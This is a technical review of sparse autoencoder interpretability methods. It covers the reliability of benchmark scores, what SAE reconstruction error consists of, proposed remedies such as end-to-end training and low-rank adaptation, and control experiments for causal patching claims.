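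In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published negative results on using SAEs to detect harmful requests. They trained probes on layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, then tested them on datasets and ways of disguising a request that were absent from training. Their measure, AUROC, is the probability that a probe rates a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. An ordinary linear probe scored 0.999 on the new data. No single SAE feature could fit even the training data well. About 20 features together could, but they did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the new data. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

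Smith and colleagues also trained a linear probe on the whole reconstruction, which tests the error term more directly because the probe can use every feature at once. On prompts like those in training, the score was only 0.002 lower than with the original activations. On the new prompts, it was 0.048 lower with the original SAE and 0.039 lower with the SAE trained further on chat data, so the probability of ranking a pair wrongly rose from about 0.1% to 4 or 5%. The error term contained information about harmful intent that mattered mainly on unfamiliar prompts, so a test on familiar prompts would have missed the loss.

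In *AxBench* (2025), the best-known comparison of methods for steering a model's output toward a chosen concept, SAEs did worse than asking for the concept in the prompt, and worse than adding the average difference between activations with and without the concept. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, dispute how much of this is due to the dictionaries. When they used labeled examples to choose and name the features, SAEs came close to LoRA, a method that fine-tunes a small number of added weights. They also found evidence that high sparsity may not be crucial for steering. Poor steering can therefore come from choosing the wrong feature in an adequate dictionary. However, SAEs are supposed to find concepts without labeled examples, so needing them removes some of the method's appeal.

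### Are the task scores any better?

If reconstruction is a weak guide, researchers could choose a dictionary by its task scores instead, but some of these scores have serious problems too. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) tested six of the SAEBench-style scores and found such problems with two of them, SCR and TPP.

One test measured SCR and TPP for four SAEs during training. With 500 features ablated, both scores fell as training went on, which would imply that a barely trained SAE is better than a finished one. TPP fell for all four SAEs with 50 or more features ablated. SCR fell for two of the four at its standard setting of 10 features.

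The scores also vary when researchers rerun a test on the same SAE with a different random seed. When TPP ablates 50 features, its average on one public SAE is 0.094, and two SAEs must differ by at least 0.083 to be reliably distinguished with a single run of each. For probing with five features on Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 datasets, the average is 0.80 and the required difference is 0.008.

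To measure how well each score separates different SAEs, Chanin divided the spread between the SAEs' average scores by the fluctuation from one training checkpoint to the next.

| Score | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|
| Squared reconstruction error | 14.2 |
| KL divergence after splicing | 10.4 |
| Loss after splicing | 8.4 |
| Probing, 113 datasets | 5.4–6.6 |
| Probing, SAEBench's original 5 datasets | 2.8–4.2 |
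| RAVEL | 2.6 |
| Automated interpretability | 1.8 |

The four SAEs in this test differed in design or sparsity. Chanin also trained four closely related Matryoshka SAEs, each with three random seeds. Only seven of 34 scores separated them with any confidence. Four of the seven measured reconstruction or its effect on predictions, two were probing scores from the 113 datasets, and one was RAVEL. The average rank correlation between scores was 0.44 for the varied SAEs and 0.08 for the similar ones, so tests could often disagree about which of two similar dictionaries is better.

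A score can separate dictionaries well without measuring their quality. The number of features in a dictionary can be counted without noise and distinguishes any two dictionaries of different widths, but it doesn't show which is better. Squared error improves steadily during training, but training minimizes it, so the improvement isn't evidence that it is a valid measure of quality. It can also stop improving long before the features settle, as the comparisons between seeds showed. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2026), Liu found that reconstruction in a small transformer trained on arithmetic took about 20 passes through the data to settle, while the features took more than 1,000.

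To test whether the scores are valid, Chanin trained 35 SAEs on SynthSAEBench, where the true features are known. The table gives each score's rank correlation with two measures of quality: how closely the learned directions match the true ones, and how accurately each feature fires when its true counterpart is present.

| Score | Features used or ablated | Correlation with matching directions | Correlation with accurate firing |
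|---|---|---|---|
| Probing for combinations of features, some outside the dictionary | 16 | +0.82 | +0.46 |
| Probing for single features | 16 | +0.49 | −0.22 |
| SCR | 10 | +0.65 | +0.41 |
| SCR | 500 | −0.64 | −0.42 |
| TPP | 10 | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| TPP | 500 | +0.60 | −0.49 |

Probing did best, but its scores hit a ceiling on single features, where nearly every SAE was more than 99% accurate even though the average cosine with the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. SCR looks acceptable with 10 features, but a perfect dictionary built from the true features scored lower on it than 11 of the 35 trained ones. Across variants of the synthetic data, the correlation between SCR and how well a dictionary matched the true directions ranged from +0.90 to −0.10. Chanin recommends using neither SCR nor TPP.

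This weakens the SAEBench evidence for Matryoshka SAEs, since SCR and TPP were two of the five measures on which they led. Their lead on RAVEL, probing and absorption doesn't depend on those scores, although Chanin did not audit absorption. RAVEL and automated interpretability need real language, so the synthetic test could not include them.

Automated interpretability scores can also mislead when they are averaged over features. Smith and colleagues describe an extreme hypothetical case in which most of a dictionary's features each respond to one specific pair of words, while a small group of uninterpretable features does all the reconstruction. The average score would be excellent, even though the features active on a typical token would be mostly uninterpretable. Weighting each feature by how often it fires would reveal the problem. So would L0, because the small group would have to be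 active on nearly every token.

### The case for reconstruction scores

*SAEBench* calls the curve of reconstruction against sparsity necessary but not sufficient for judging an SAE. The strongest argument that the curve is necessary is that no method using only the features can access information missing from the reconstruction. In the harmful-request test, even a probe with access to every feature could not recover all of that information.

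Reconstruction is also more informative within one family of dictionaries than between families. Gao and colleagues found that, for TopK SAEs with the same L0 and different widths, squared error predicted the increase in the network's loss very well. In their tests, wider dictionaries were also generally better at recognizing known concepts, with features that were easier to explain and had more limited effects on the output. *SAEBench* found that several scores got worse with width, so this pattern may not extend to other tasks.

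Smith and colleagues conclude that researchers should spend much less effort on small gains in the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction. Their group gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority after these results, but still considers SAEs useful for exploration, when a researcher doesn't yet know what to look for. Early in their project, for example, one of the SAE features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks. Only the harmless dataset contained questions, so a probe could have succeeded without detecting harm. They fixed the data before training the final probes, so the SAE contributed to the linear probe's near-perfect score.

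Kantamneni and colleagues made similar discoveries. One feature that separated human from AI-written text fired mainly on punctuation, because the AI texts usually ended in a period and the human ones in a space. Another seemed to detect ungrammatical sentences that a well-known dataset had labeled as grammatical. The researchers later found both problems again by looking at the text to which an ordinary logistic regression responded most strongly, so an SAE wasn't strictly necessary. But by then they already knew what to look for, so this is weaker evidence that they would have found the problems using the simpler method first.

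A dictionary with a large reconstruction error can still be useful for this kind of work, because the researcher can check its suggestions against the data. An experiment that uses the dictionary to measure a causal effect has no such check unless the researcher adds one.

### Classification and causal claims

One of Chanin's tests separates the scores relevant to classification from those relevant to interventions. He took a public Gemma Scope SAE and shuffled the directions in its decoder. Every feature still fired on the same text, but now wrote another feature's direction into the activation. Any ablation or patch through this dictionary would be meaningless.

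| Score | Original SAE | Shuffled decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Probing, five features | 0.858 | 0.857 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 |
| SCR | 0.208 | −0.002 |
| TPP | 0.046 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL | 0.697 | 0.290 |

Probing and automated interpretability scores didn't change, because they depend only on when features fire. High scores are evidence that a feature can identify a kind of text, but not evidence about what ablating it will do. The negative probing results are limited in the same way. Features that are poor at detecting harmful requests may still be good for studying some other computation, and the network may not use "harmful intent" as a single concept. The probe on the reconstruction shows that the error contains information about harmful intent, but only an intervention can show whether the later layers use it.

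SCR and TPP depend on the decoder, but they measure how an ablation affects a separate classifier. The network's later layers never run, so these scores would be weak evidence about the network's own computation even if they were reliable.

Steering runs the later layers, so *AxBench* and the reply by Jørgensen and Hansen both concern causal effects. But they test whether adding a direction can produce a behavior, not whether the network normally uses that direction to produce it. A dictionary could be useful for one of these purposes but not the other.

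The two remaining measures are the change in predictions after splicing and RAVEL, the benchmark score closest to a patching experiment. RAVEL copies chosen feature strengths from a prompt about one city to a prompt about another, decodes them, inserts the result into the network and checks what the network then writes. Because the decoded features replace the activation, both reconstruction error and feature quality can affect the result. The test also trains a selector to choose which features to copy, so a good score may depend on a large group of features and doesn't validate any one of them. The SAEBench version works only with Gemma 2 2B, so a researcher studying another network would have to build an equivalent test.

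## Reducing the error by changing the dictionary or the model

A smaller reconstruction error would distort every ablation and patch less. Researchers have tried to reduce the error, or its effect on the output, by changing how a dictionary encodes activations, the dictionary's design or training target, or the model itself. How much these changes can help depends on what the error consists of.

### What the error consists of

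Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the public dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B and 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They treat an activation as a sparse sum of true features plus a dense part that a few directions can't represent. If a dictionary has learned the m most common features, its error is

e = Σ_{i>m} wᵢyᵢ + Dense(x) + Σ_{i≤m} (wᵢyᵢ − ŵᵢŷᵢ)

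Here yᵢ is the direction of a true feature, wᵢ is its strength, and the hats mark the dictionary's estimates. The first sum contains the features that the dictionary lacks, which a wider dictionary could learn. The last sum contains errors in its estimates of the features it has, such as shrinkage.

Nobody can observe these parts separately in a real network, so Engels and colleagues used two regressions to look for indirect evidence. They collected about 247,000 activations from 300 passages, leaving out the first 200 tokens of each because early tokens are easier to reconstruct. They fitted the regressions on 150,000 activations and tested them on the rest.

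The first regression predicts the error vector as a linear function of the activation, Bx + c. It predicts some kinds of error exactly. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the dictionary had no feature for the vertical concept, so the vertical part of the error always equaled x₂. In the real dictionaries, the regression explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error. It explained less for wider dictionaries and for those with more active features.

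Shrinkage doesn't account for this. Gemma Scope's reconstructions are about 10% shorter than the activations, but if the regression only corrected their length, the error it predicted would point along the activation x. The cosine between the predicted error and x was only about 0.5.

Shi and colleagues point out that these percentages average the scores of the individual coordinates, so they aren't shares of the total error. For example, if one coordinate of the error has a variance of 9 and a score of 20%, and another has a variance of 1 and a score of 80%, the average score is 50%, but the regression explains 26% of the total variance.

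The second regression predicts the squared length of the error and explained 70% to 95% of the variance. We would expect this if missing features made up much of the error. Suppose all features are perpendicular, and each missing feature is either absent or present with a fixed strength sᵢ. The squared length of the missing features' sum is then the sum of sᵢ² over those present, which equals a·x for the vector a = Σ sᵢyᵢ. Real features overlap and vary in strength, so the prediction is less accurate.

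### What a wider dictionary leaves behind

Engels and colleagues use "nonlinear error" for the part of the error that the linear map can't predict. In layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, its share of the activation's variance stayed roughly constant as dictionaries became wider with the same number of active features, but fell when more features were active. In the other layers they examined, it also fell somewhat with width.

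For the 9B layer, with about 60 features active, Shi and colleagues give the fitted curve for the total error as

FVU ≈ 0.186 + 2.708 n^(−0.317)

where n is the number of features in the dictionary. The formula gives 31% for 16,384 features, 25% for 131,072 and 22% for about a million. A dictionary 64 times as wide therefore removes less than a third of the error, and no width brings the formula below 18.6%.

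Gao and colleagues also needed a constant term to fit their results for GPT-4. Their constant depends on sparsity, falling from 20% with 32 active features to 17% with 256. With 60 active features, it would be 18.9%, which is very close to the Gemma value. However, the two studies prepared their activations differently, and the agreement may be a coincidence.

Gao and colleagues suggest that unstructured noise in the activations, which dictionaries model poorly, might explain the constant. In their control on random Gaussian data, the error fell with dictionary width n roughly as n^(−0.04), compared with n^(−0.26) for GPT-2's activations. By these exponents, doubling the width removes about 3% of the error on noise and 16% on real activations.

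The error that a wider dictionary doesn't remove still affects the model's output. At layer 20 of the 9B model, Engels and colleagues added either the linear or the nonlinear error back to the reconstruction before splicing it into the model. Adding either one reduced the loss roughly in proportion to the size of the error added. Larger and smaller dictionaries also reconstructed mostly the same tokens badly, so if one dictionary reconstructs a prompt badly, a wider one probably will too.

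This is good evidence that width alone won't remove the bias from an experiment at a fixed sparsity, but it doesn't prove that there is a floor. The flat trend appears in two layers, and the 18.6% is an extrapolation beyond the widths anyone has measured. Shi and colleagues stress that this figure comes from one fitted curve and isn't a limit for every method.

The claim that nonlinear error consists mainly of the dictionary's own mistakes is less certain. To test it, Engels and colleagues used SAE reconstructions as stand-ins for activations, because the features in a reconstruction are known. They hid some features and added controlled amounts of noise, either to the stand-in activations or to the SAE's output. Their estimates of the dense part and of the dictionary's mistakes correlated with the corresponding noise at 0.98 and 0.90, respectively. But a similar test failed when they built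 the activations from random directions, so the method depends on how real features are arranged.

New dictionaries trained on the two kinds of error also differed only modestly. The one trained on linear error had an FVU of 54%, compared with 59% for nonlinear error, and its features were about five percentage points more interpretable. If nonlinear error had no learnable features, the gap would probably be wider.

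### Better encoding and earlier layers

An SAE's encoder computes all the feature strengths in one step, and they may not be the best strengths for the decoder's directions. Inference-time optimization keeps the decoder but replaces the encoder with a search for strengths that reconstruct each activation better. Engels and colleagues used a greedy search called gradient pursuit, with the same number of active features as the original encoder. This reduced the unexplained variance by only 3–5% and left the nonlinear error almost unchanged.

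Most of the error therefore doesn't come from a poor choice of strengths, although a greedy search may miss the best combination. The method leaves the network and the feature directions unchanged, but it can change which features are active, and a better fit doesn't make those features more accurate. Shi and colleagues describe a synthetic benchmark where encoders based on a related search reconstructed activations well but recovered the true features poorly. The encoders had reduced the error by exploiting overlaps between the true directions. An ablation needs to remove the right concept, so the lower error wouldn't justify the worse feature recovery.

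Engels and colleagues also tried to predict the error at layer 20 from the SAE reconstructions of the previous layer's residual stream and of the attention and MLP outputs added to it. These reconstructions predicted 6–10% of the error and 4–14% of its nonlinear part.

This could make a circuit more complete, though it doesn't make the error smaller. An error node in an attribution graph has no incoming edges, and a regression like this would connect part of it to earlier features. The connection is only a correlation, so an experimenter would still need to ablate the earlier features and check that the later error changes as predicted. Even then, at least 90% of the error would remain untraced.

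### Linear paths around the features

A skip transcoder adds a linear path from the MLP's input to its predicted output:

ŷ = Σᵢ fᵢ(x) vᵢ + Wx + b

In a skip transcoder, the features do not need to reproduce the part of the MLP's computation that is approximately linear. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) reports that this lowers the reconstruction error. It also predicts that skip transcoders will be better for circuit analysis, but does not test this. They can suffer from absorption as much as SAEs do.

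The linear path has a clear advantage over an error node in causal experiments because it responds to changes in the MLP's input. When a perturbation δ reaches that input, the path's output changes by Wδ, while a recorded error stays constant. A researcher can also trace the path back to earlier features, because a feature that writes along vⱼ contributes Wvⱼ times its strength. But W is a single matrix fitted to all the training text, and the MLP's response to a small change can differ from prompt to prompt, so the path may respond in the wrong way on any particular prompt. The path is also dense, so its contribution to the output has no labels.

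An SAE can't have an unrestricted skip connection. Its input and its target are the same activation, so the identity map would reconstruct everything perfectly and leave the features with nothing to do. Engels and colleagues suggest a restricted version, a low-rank dense side channel, which in its simplest form would be

x̂ = Σᵢ fᵢ(x) vᵢ + UVx + b

where V reduces the activation to a few numbers and U turns them back into a vector. They did not build one. The 15–72% that their regression explained is an optimistic guide to what it might recover, because the regression used a full matrix. The fix that Delisle and Tan use for massive activations, which stores the component along the dominant direction separately, is similar to a side channel with a single number.

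A side channel would move part of the error into a component with known inputs, but it wouldn't explain that part. A 50-dimensional side channel would carry 50 unlabeled numbers per token, as many as the number of active features in a typical dictionary.

### Training the dictionary on the network's output

Squared error treats every direction in the activation equally, whether or not the later layers use it. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, train the dictionary on what its reconstruction does to the output instead. They splice the reconstruction into the frozen network and minimize

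L = KL(spliced output, original output) + φ Σᵢ fᵢ(x)

At layer 6 of GPT-2 small, splicing in an ordinary SAE with 43 active features raised the model's loss by 0.228 nats, equivalent to a 20% fall in the correct token's probability. An end-to-end SAE with 40 active features raised the loss by 0.099 nats, equivalent to a 9% fall. With between 50 and 300 active features, end-to-end SAEs raised the loss by less than 45% as much as ordinary SAEs did. The end-to-end SAEs took 2 to 3.5 times as long to train.

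One reason for the gain is that ordinary training produces features for variance that the network hardly uses. Shi and colleagues cite the direction with the highest variance at one layer, which had almost no effect on the output after the first token. An ordinary dictionary had 593 features for this direction, while an end-to-end dictionary had two.

### Matching the output by another route

The main objection to training the dictionary on the model's output is that a reconstruction can give the right output for the wrong reason. Suppose the output is x₁ + x₂, the activation is (3, 1), and the dictionary has one feature, with direction (1, 0). Training on squared error, with no sparsity penalty, gives the feature a strength of 3. Training on the output gives it a strength of 4, because the reconstruction (4, 0) produces the correct output.

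| Training target | Error | Splice cost (change in output) | Effect of ablating the feature | True effect of the horizontal concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | (0, 1) | −1 | −3 | −3 |
| Output | (−1, 1) | 0 | −4 | −3 |

Splicing in the reconstruction from the dictionary trained on the output leaves the model's output unchanged, but this dictionary has a larger error. Its one feature includes the vertical concept's contribution, so ablating that feature exaggerates the horizontal concept's effect. Keeping the error term doesn't correct this, because subtracting (4, 0) from the real activation leaves (−1, 1), whose output is 0, so the measured effect is still −4.

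Training on the output reduces g·e, the error's first-order effect in the Taylor expansion, without requiring e to be small. This removes the bias from a mixed comparison, but can do so by giving features the wrong strengths or directions.

Braun and colleagues recognized this risk and found signs of it. With a pure end-to-end SAE, activations at every later layer were much further from their original values than with an ordinary SAE, although the outputs were similar. The features also varied a lot between random seeds, which suggests that many different sets can produce the same output.

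To fix this, they added the squared error at all the later layers to the loss. Dictionaries trained this way kept most of the gain. Splicing one in at layer 6 raised the network's cross-entropy loss by 0.124 nats, with 37 active features. These dictionaries had about the same error at later layers as an ordinary SAE, and their features were consistent across seeds. They are the better choice for causal work, but the extra terms only require the network to pass through similar activations on unedited text. In the example, if a later layer receives only the total x₁ + x₂, its activations would also match exactly, and the ablation would still be wrong.

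The error at the dictionary's own layer also remains larger than an ordinary SAE's, because the training loss doesn't penalize it. An experimenter who keeps the error term therefore leaves more of the activation outside the features. Splicing in this dictionary's reconstruction raises the model's loss only slightly, but that doesn't help here because the experiment never replaces the activation with the reconstruction alone.

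Lee and Heimersheim pushed GPT-2's activations along inactive features from both ordinary and end-to-end dictionaries. Among dictionaries with about 30 active features, pure end-to-end features changed the output least. Features trained with the later-layer terms also had less effect than ordinary ones for small pushes, but the difference shrank as the pushes grew.

Lee and Heimersheim suggest that end-to-end features are spread more evenly over all directions, including those that the network barely responds to. Braun and colleagues had found that these features are further apart, which fits this explanation. Lee and Heimersheim also warn that comparing dictionaries at equal L0 may be unfair, since end-to-end ones explain more of the network's performance with the same number of features. The result weakens the claim that end-to-end features are functionally more important, but it doesn't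 establish what ablating them would show, because adding an inactive feature isn't the same as removing an active one.

When Lee and Heimersheim lengthened the end-to-end reconstruction errors, the KL divergence stayed low up to a length of about 50 and then rose sharply. For comparison, two real activations at this layer are about 82 apart on average. The output is therefore insensitive to these errors only over a limited range, which is worrying for patching because a large edit might take the activation outside that range.

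### A short fine-tune on the output

Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, found that most of the benefit doesn't need full end-to-end training. He trained SAEs on squared error for 475 million tokens, then on a combined loss for another 25 million:

L = ½ (‖x − x̂‖² + α · KL), with α = squared error / KL

Resetting α for every batch keeps the two loss terms equal in size, so the sparsity penalty doesn't need retuning. After the fine-tune, splicing in the reconstruction raised the model's loss by 20–50% less than before. On Gemma 2 2B, the fine-tune matched or beat full end-to-end training with 40, 80 or 160 active features, in about half the time, but did worse with 20.

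Other corrections gave similar gains, and combining them added little. A small linear or nonlinear adapter placed after the SAE achieved about 60% of the improvement from fine-tuning, and rank-2 updates to the SAE's own weights achieved more than half. Karvonen concludes that SAEs trained on squared error share a simple source of error that is easy to correct.

An adapter placed after the SAE receives only the reconstruction, so it can't restore information that the SAE lost. The adapter result therefore shows that more than half of the gain from fine-tuning doesn't require recovering any of that information. A dictionary could improve the spliced model's loss by this much and still lack the concept that an experimenter wants to patch.

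On SAEBench, fine-tuning improved probing and RAVEL scores for ReLU SAEs but lowered their SCR scores. For TopK SAEs, it improved SCR and TPP scores but worsened RAVEL scores. Chanin's evidence against SCR and TPP is a reason to give more weight to the RAVEL scores, which suggest that fine-tuning helps ReLU dictionaries and may slightly harm TopK ones. Full end-to-end training did notably worse than the other methods on RAVEL and absorption, despite a similar splice cost.

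Karvonen suggests that end-to-end dictionaries may score worse on these benchmarks because they are more faithful to the network, whose real representations may be more entangled than the benchmarks reward. This can't be inferred from a low score alone. Supporting it would require a test in which end-to-end features predicted the effects of interventions better than ordinary features did.

Fine-tuning also changes the features. In three of the four configurations Karvonen examined, the decoder directions moved more than the encoder directions. Labels based on when a feature fires may still apply, but an experimenter should measure ablation effects again.

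### Adapting the network to the dictionary

Chen and colleagues leave the dictionary alone and change the network. They add a low-rank update to the weight matrices,

W → W + AB

where A and B are thin matrices with few parameters, and train only these to bring the spliced network's output closer to the original's. For Gemma Scope dictionaries, 15 million tokens of training reduced the splice cost by 30–55%, to between 0.01 and 0.17 nats. Adapting only the layer after the dictionary achieved 88% of the improvement from adapting all the later layers.

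The method is most useful with several dictionaries at once. With seven inserted into Llama 3.1 8B, it reduced the loss from 7.83 to 2.78 nats, which makes the correct token about 156 times as likely. With three, it reduced the loss from 3.55 to 2.45 nats. A circuit researcher could then study how features at different layers affect one another without an error node at each layer.

However, the adaptation made the loss worse on 37% of tokens. Splicing in one SAE lowered Gemma 2 2B's MMLU score by 5.1 percentage points, and the adaptation recovered only 1.6 of them.

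An adapted network is different from the one under study. In the earlier example, suppose the dictionary returns (3, 0), and the vertical concept is always a third as strong as the horizontal concept in the training text. Increasing the later layer's weight on x₁ from 1 to 4/3 restores the correct output of 4. The adapted network has learned to estimate the missing vertical concept from the horizontal one, so ablating the horizontal feature changes its output by −4 instead of −3.

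Chen and colleagues reply that they train the adapted network to match the original, so it is more faithful than an unadapted network with the same SAE inserted. They also found that the adapted network's later activations were slightly closer to the original's, which is evidence against its computing the output in a wholly different way. But both arguments concern unedited text, and both hold for the example. Chen and colleagues acknowledge they have not shown that their method finds more faithful circuits.

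An experimenter can undo adaptation, which gives it one advantage over training the dictionary on the output. If only the layers after the dictionary change, the features and their strengths stay the same, so the experimenter can use the adapted network to find candidate features, then ablate them in the original network with the error term in place. In the example, this gives the correct −3. Adapting the earlier layers too removes this advantage, because the dictionary then receives different activations.

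For a single dictionary, Karvonen's fine-tuning reduced the loss slightly more than low-rank adaptation and left the network unchanged. That makes it the better default, unless the experiment requires keeping an existing dictionary's features or inserting several dictionaries together.

### The remedies compared

In the last column, preserving the mechanism means that the features, or the network containing them, respond to interventions the way the original network does. None of these studies measured this directly.

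| Remedy | Reconstruction error | Splice cost | Mechanism preserved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wider dictionary | Falls slowly, toward a fitted 19% in one Gemma layer | Falls with the error | Not known; the features change with width |
| Better encoding at inference | 3–5% lower | Not measured | Network unchanged; accuracy of the new strengths not known |
| Prediction from earlier layers | Unchanged, but 6–10% becomes traceable | Unchanged | Network unchanged; the links are correlations |
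| Skip connection in a transcoder | Lower | Depends on the transcoder | Not known; the linear path responds to edits but has no labels |
| Dense side channel | Not tested | Not tested | Not known |
| End-to-end training | Higher at the dictionary's layer and later ones | At least 55% lower at equal L0 | Doubtful; later activations diverge |
| End-to-end training with later-layer terms | Higher at the dictionary's layer, similar at later ones | At least 55% lower at equal L0 | Not known; later activations stay close |
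| Short fine-tune on KL and squared error | Still part of the training loss | 20–50% lower | Not known; RAVEL results are mixed |
| Low-rank adaptation of later layers | Unchanged | 30–55% lower | Not in the adapted network, whose weights differ; the original remains available for testing |

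## Checks to run before drawing a causal conclusion

If patching a few features changes the network's output, an experimenter can test the result with a short series of controls, most of which need only a few extra runs. The numbers in the example below are invented.

This example again uses subject-verb agreement, with "The teacher" as the clean input and "The teachers" as the patch input, each two tokens long. The output measure m is higher when the network predicts "are" more strongly relative to "is". It is −2.0 on the clean input and +2.0 on the patch input. The experimenter picks five features that seem to represent plural number in the residual stream at the last token, halfway through the network. Copying their strengths from the plural run, while keeping the reconstruction error from the singular run, raises m by 1.2.

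### Splicing, and the edit with and without the error

The first check is to splice the unedited reconstruction into the model on both inputs, which shows whether the dictionary preserves the difference under study. In the example, m moves from −2.0 to −1.8 on the singular prompt and from 2.0 to 0.9 on the plural one. The gap between the prompts shrinks from 4.0 to 2.7, so the reconstructions lose about a third of the distinction. If the gap had nearly vanished, the features could not carry grammatical number without the error term. The average loss on ordinary text barely depends on one pair of verbs, so it could easily fail to reveal this problem.

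The next check is to run the five-feature edit twice, once keeping the error and once deleting it from both the edited run and its baseline. If the effects are, for example, 1.2 and 0.9, they have the same sign and a similar size, so the conclusion doesn't depend on how the experimenter handled the error. Opposite signs, or an effect in only one version, would mean that deleting the error changed how the later layers respond to these features. In that case the version that keeps the error is closer to the original network, but readers still need both effects.

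### Accounting for the whole patch

Replacing only the singular error with the plural one, while keeping the singular features, tests whether the error itself carries grammatical number. In the example, this raises m by 1.0, whereas an error with no information about number would leave m roughly unchanged. The increase could also be a side effect of combining parts of two activations. Inserting the error from another singular prompt, such as "The doctor", helps check for this, because that error shouldn't favor "are". If the plural error didn't change m, it might still matter, but only in combination with the plural features.

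*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* includes an ablation version of this control. It replaces each activation with the average activation plus the prompt's own reconstruction error, which removes what the features contributed on that prompt. It then compares the drop in task performance with the drop from using the average activation alone. If the network still performs the task well when the error is included, the error was enough without the features.

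In the fourth control, the experimenter patches all the features and the error together. Since x = x̂ + e, the result is the plural activation, so m must rise by the same amount as when the experimenter patches the raw activation, apart from rounding. A rise of 3.7 instead of 4.0 would indicate a bug, such as an error recorded at the wrong token or a missing offset b. Even a useless dictionary passes this check, so passing is not evidence that the dictionary is good.

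The raw patch can also be checked. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove in *Whose Effect Is It?* that copying every activation at one layer from an aligned input of the same length has exactly the same effect as replacing the input. In the example, only the last token differs, and in most language models a token can't affect the tokens before it, so the activations for "The" are identical in both runs. Patching the last token therefore copies everything that differs, and the effect must equal the difference between the two runs, 2.0 − (−2.0) = 4.0.

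Four runs give the full account.

| Features from | Error from | m | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The teacher" | "The teacher" | −2.0 | 0 |
| "The teachers" | "The teacher" | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| "The teacher" | "The teachers" | −1.0 | 1.0 |
| "The teachers" | "The teachers" | 2.0 | 4.0 |

The features and the error have separate effects of 2.4 and 1.0, which leaves an interaction of

4.0 − 2.4 − 1.0 = 0.6

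The interaction of 0.6 can't be attributed to the features alone or to the error alone. Plural features raise m by 2.4 when the error is singular and by 3.0 when it is plural, so their share of the whole effect is 60% or 75%, depending on which part the experimenter patches first. The error needs its own run, because subtracting the 2.4 from the whole effect would give 1.6 for the error, while patching it alone gives 1.0. Repeating the five-feature edit with the plural error in place would show how much of the 0.6 involves those five features.

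### The claim these numbers support

Patching the five features has an effect of 1.2, which is 30% of the whole effect and 50% of the feature part. This supports the claim that, at this layer and for this pair of prompts, setting five features to their plural strengths and leaving everything else singular produces 30% of the effect of patching the whole activation.

These patching results don't support the claim that the five features make up half of the network's representation of grammatical number, because the 50% leaves out the 1.6 that comes from the reconstruction error and its interaction with the features. The results also don't show that the other features would produce the remaining 1.2 by themselves, since features can interact with one another as well as with the error.

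The choice of measure also affects the result. After the five-feature edit, m is −0.8, so "is" is still 2.2 times as likely as "are". After patching all the features, m is 0.4, and "are" is 1.5 times as likely as "is". If a study counted only changes in the preferred verb, the five features would score zero and the whole dictionary would score 100%.

When there are many pairs of prompts, dividing the average feature effect by the average whole effect is safer than averaging the percentages, because a pair with a whole effect of 0.1 and a feature effect of 0.5 would add a value of 500% to that average. The experimenter should also use one set of prompts to choose the features and another to measure their effects.

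The test prompts should include some that the network gets wrong. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, studied circuits of attention heads and connections in GPT-2 small. The network had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" with "Mary". When everything outside the circuit was replaced with its average activation, the circuits chose the same name as the network on 97.3–99.5% of the prompts it got right, but on only 11.4–41.7% of those it got wrong. These circuits contain no dictionary, so reconstruction error can't explain the gap. If a feature circuit failed in a similar way, an average over prompts that the network mostly gets right would hide the failure.

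### Random edits of the same size

The fifth control tests whether any edit of this size would have had the same effect. The experimenter patches many random sets of five features, scaled so that each edit moves the activation as far as the original edit did, and then adds random directions of that length. If 200 random sets change m by 0.05 on average and by 0.4 at most, an effect of 1.2 is clearly larger than random sets produce. If many of them reach 1.0, the effect is not specific to the five features.

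Random features used as a control must differ in activation between the two prompts, because patching a feature that is inactive on both changes nothing and makes the control too easy to beat. Random directions chosen without regard to the distribution of real activations are also too easy to beat, so differences between unrelated activations make a better control.

An edit can also push the output in the same direction regardless of the input. Zhang and colleagues found that adding back some omitted attention heads raised the share of errors that their circuit reproduced from 14.2% to 75.1%. This was more than they got from random additions of matched size or from biasing the output toward the wrong name. They needed the second comparison because such a bias had reproduced at least as many errors as some of their other attempted fixes. In the verb example, the equivalent check is to copy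 the five features from one singular prompt into another, which should have little effect, and from a singular prompt into a plural one, which should lower m.

### Ablation specificity

Random edits test whether the chosen features are unusual. Ablation specificity, which Bal defines in a July 2026 audit of SAE features, tests whether their effect is limited to the right output:

ablation specificity = drop in the target output / average absolute change in the other outputs

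If ablating a feature lowers the output for its concept by 0.6 and changes the outputs for other concepts by 0.02 on average, its specificity is 30. A value near 1 means the ablation affects the target about as much as it affects other concepts on average. The same ratio works for a patch. If the five-feature edit changes ten unrelated measures, such as the preference for past over present tense, by 0.1 on average, its specificity is 12.

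Specificity is the drop in the target output divided by the change in the other outputs. In Bal's toy network, the median specificity was 134 for the better of two SAEs and 68 for the worse one. For seven features of a public GPT-2 SAE, it was only 1.6, with a 95% interval from 0.05 to 5.3. The sample is small, and the GPT-2 test had to define each concept by a handful of prompts, but the result is a reason not to assume that features in real models have specific effects. A feature that hardly matters can also have high specificity, since a drop of 0.001 gives a ratio of 100 if the other outputs change by 0.00001. Papers should therefore report the drop alongside the ratio.

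A specificity of zero can mean either that the feature fires without affecting the target or that it never fires when the concept is present. Bal distinguishes the two by also recording the fraction of inputs containing the concept on which the feature fires.

This fraction was zero for the two features described earlier in the better SAE, which fired only for the opposite concept. Each lay along its own concept's axis with a cosine above 0.999, and forcing them on with the sign reversed still raised the right output, with steering specificities of 203 and 310. A feature can therefore lie along the right axis and work for steering but have no causal effect when ablated.

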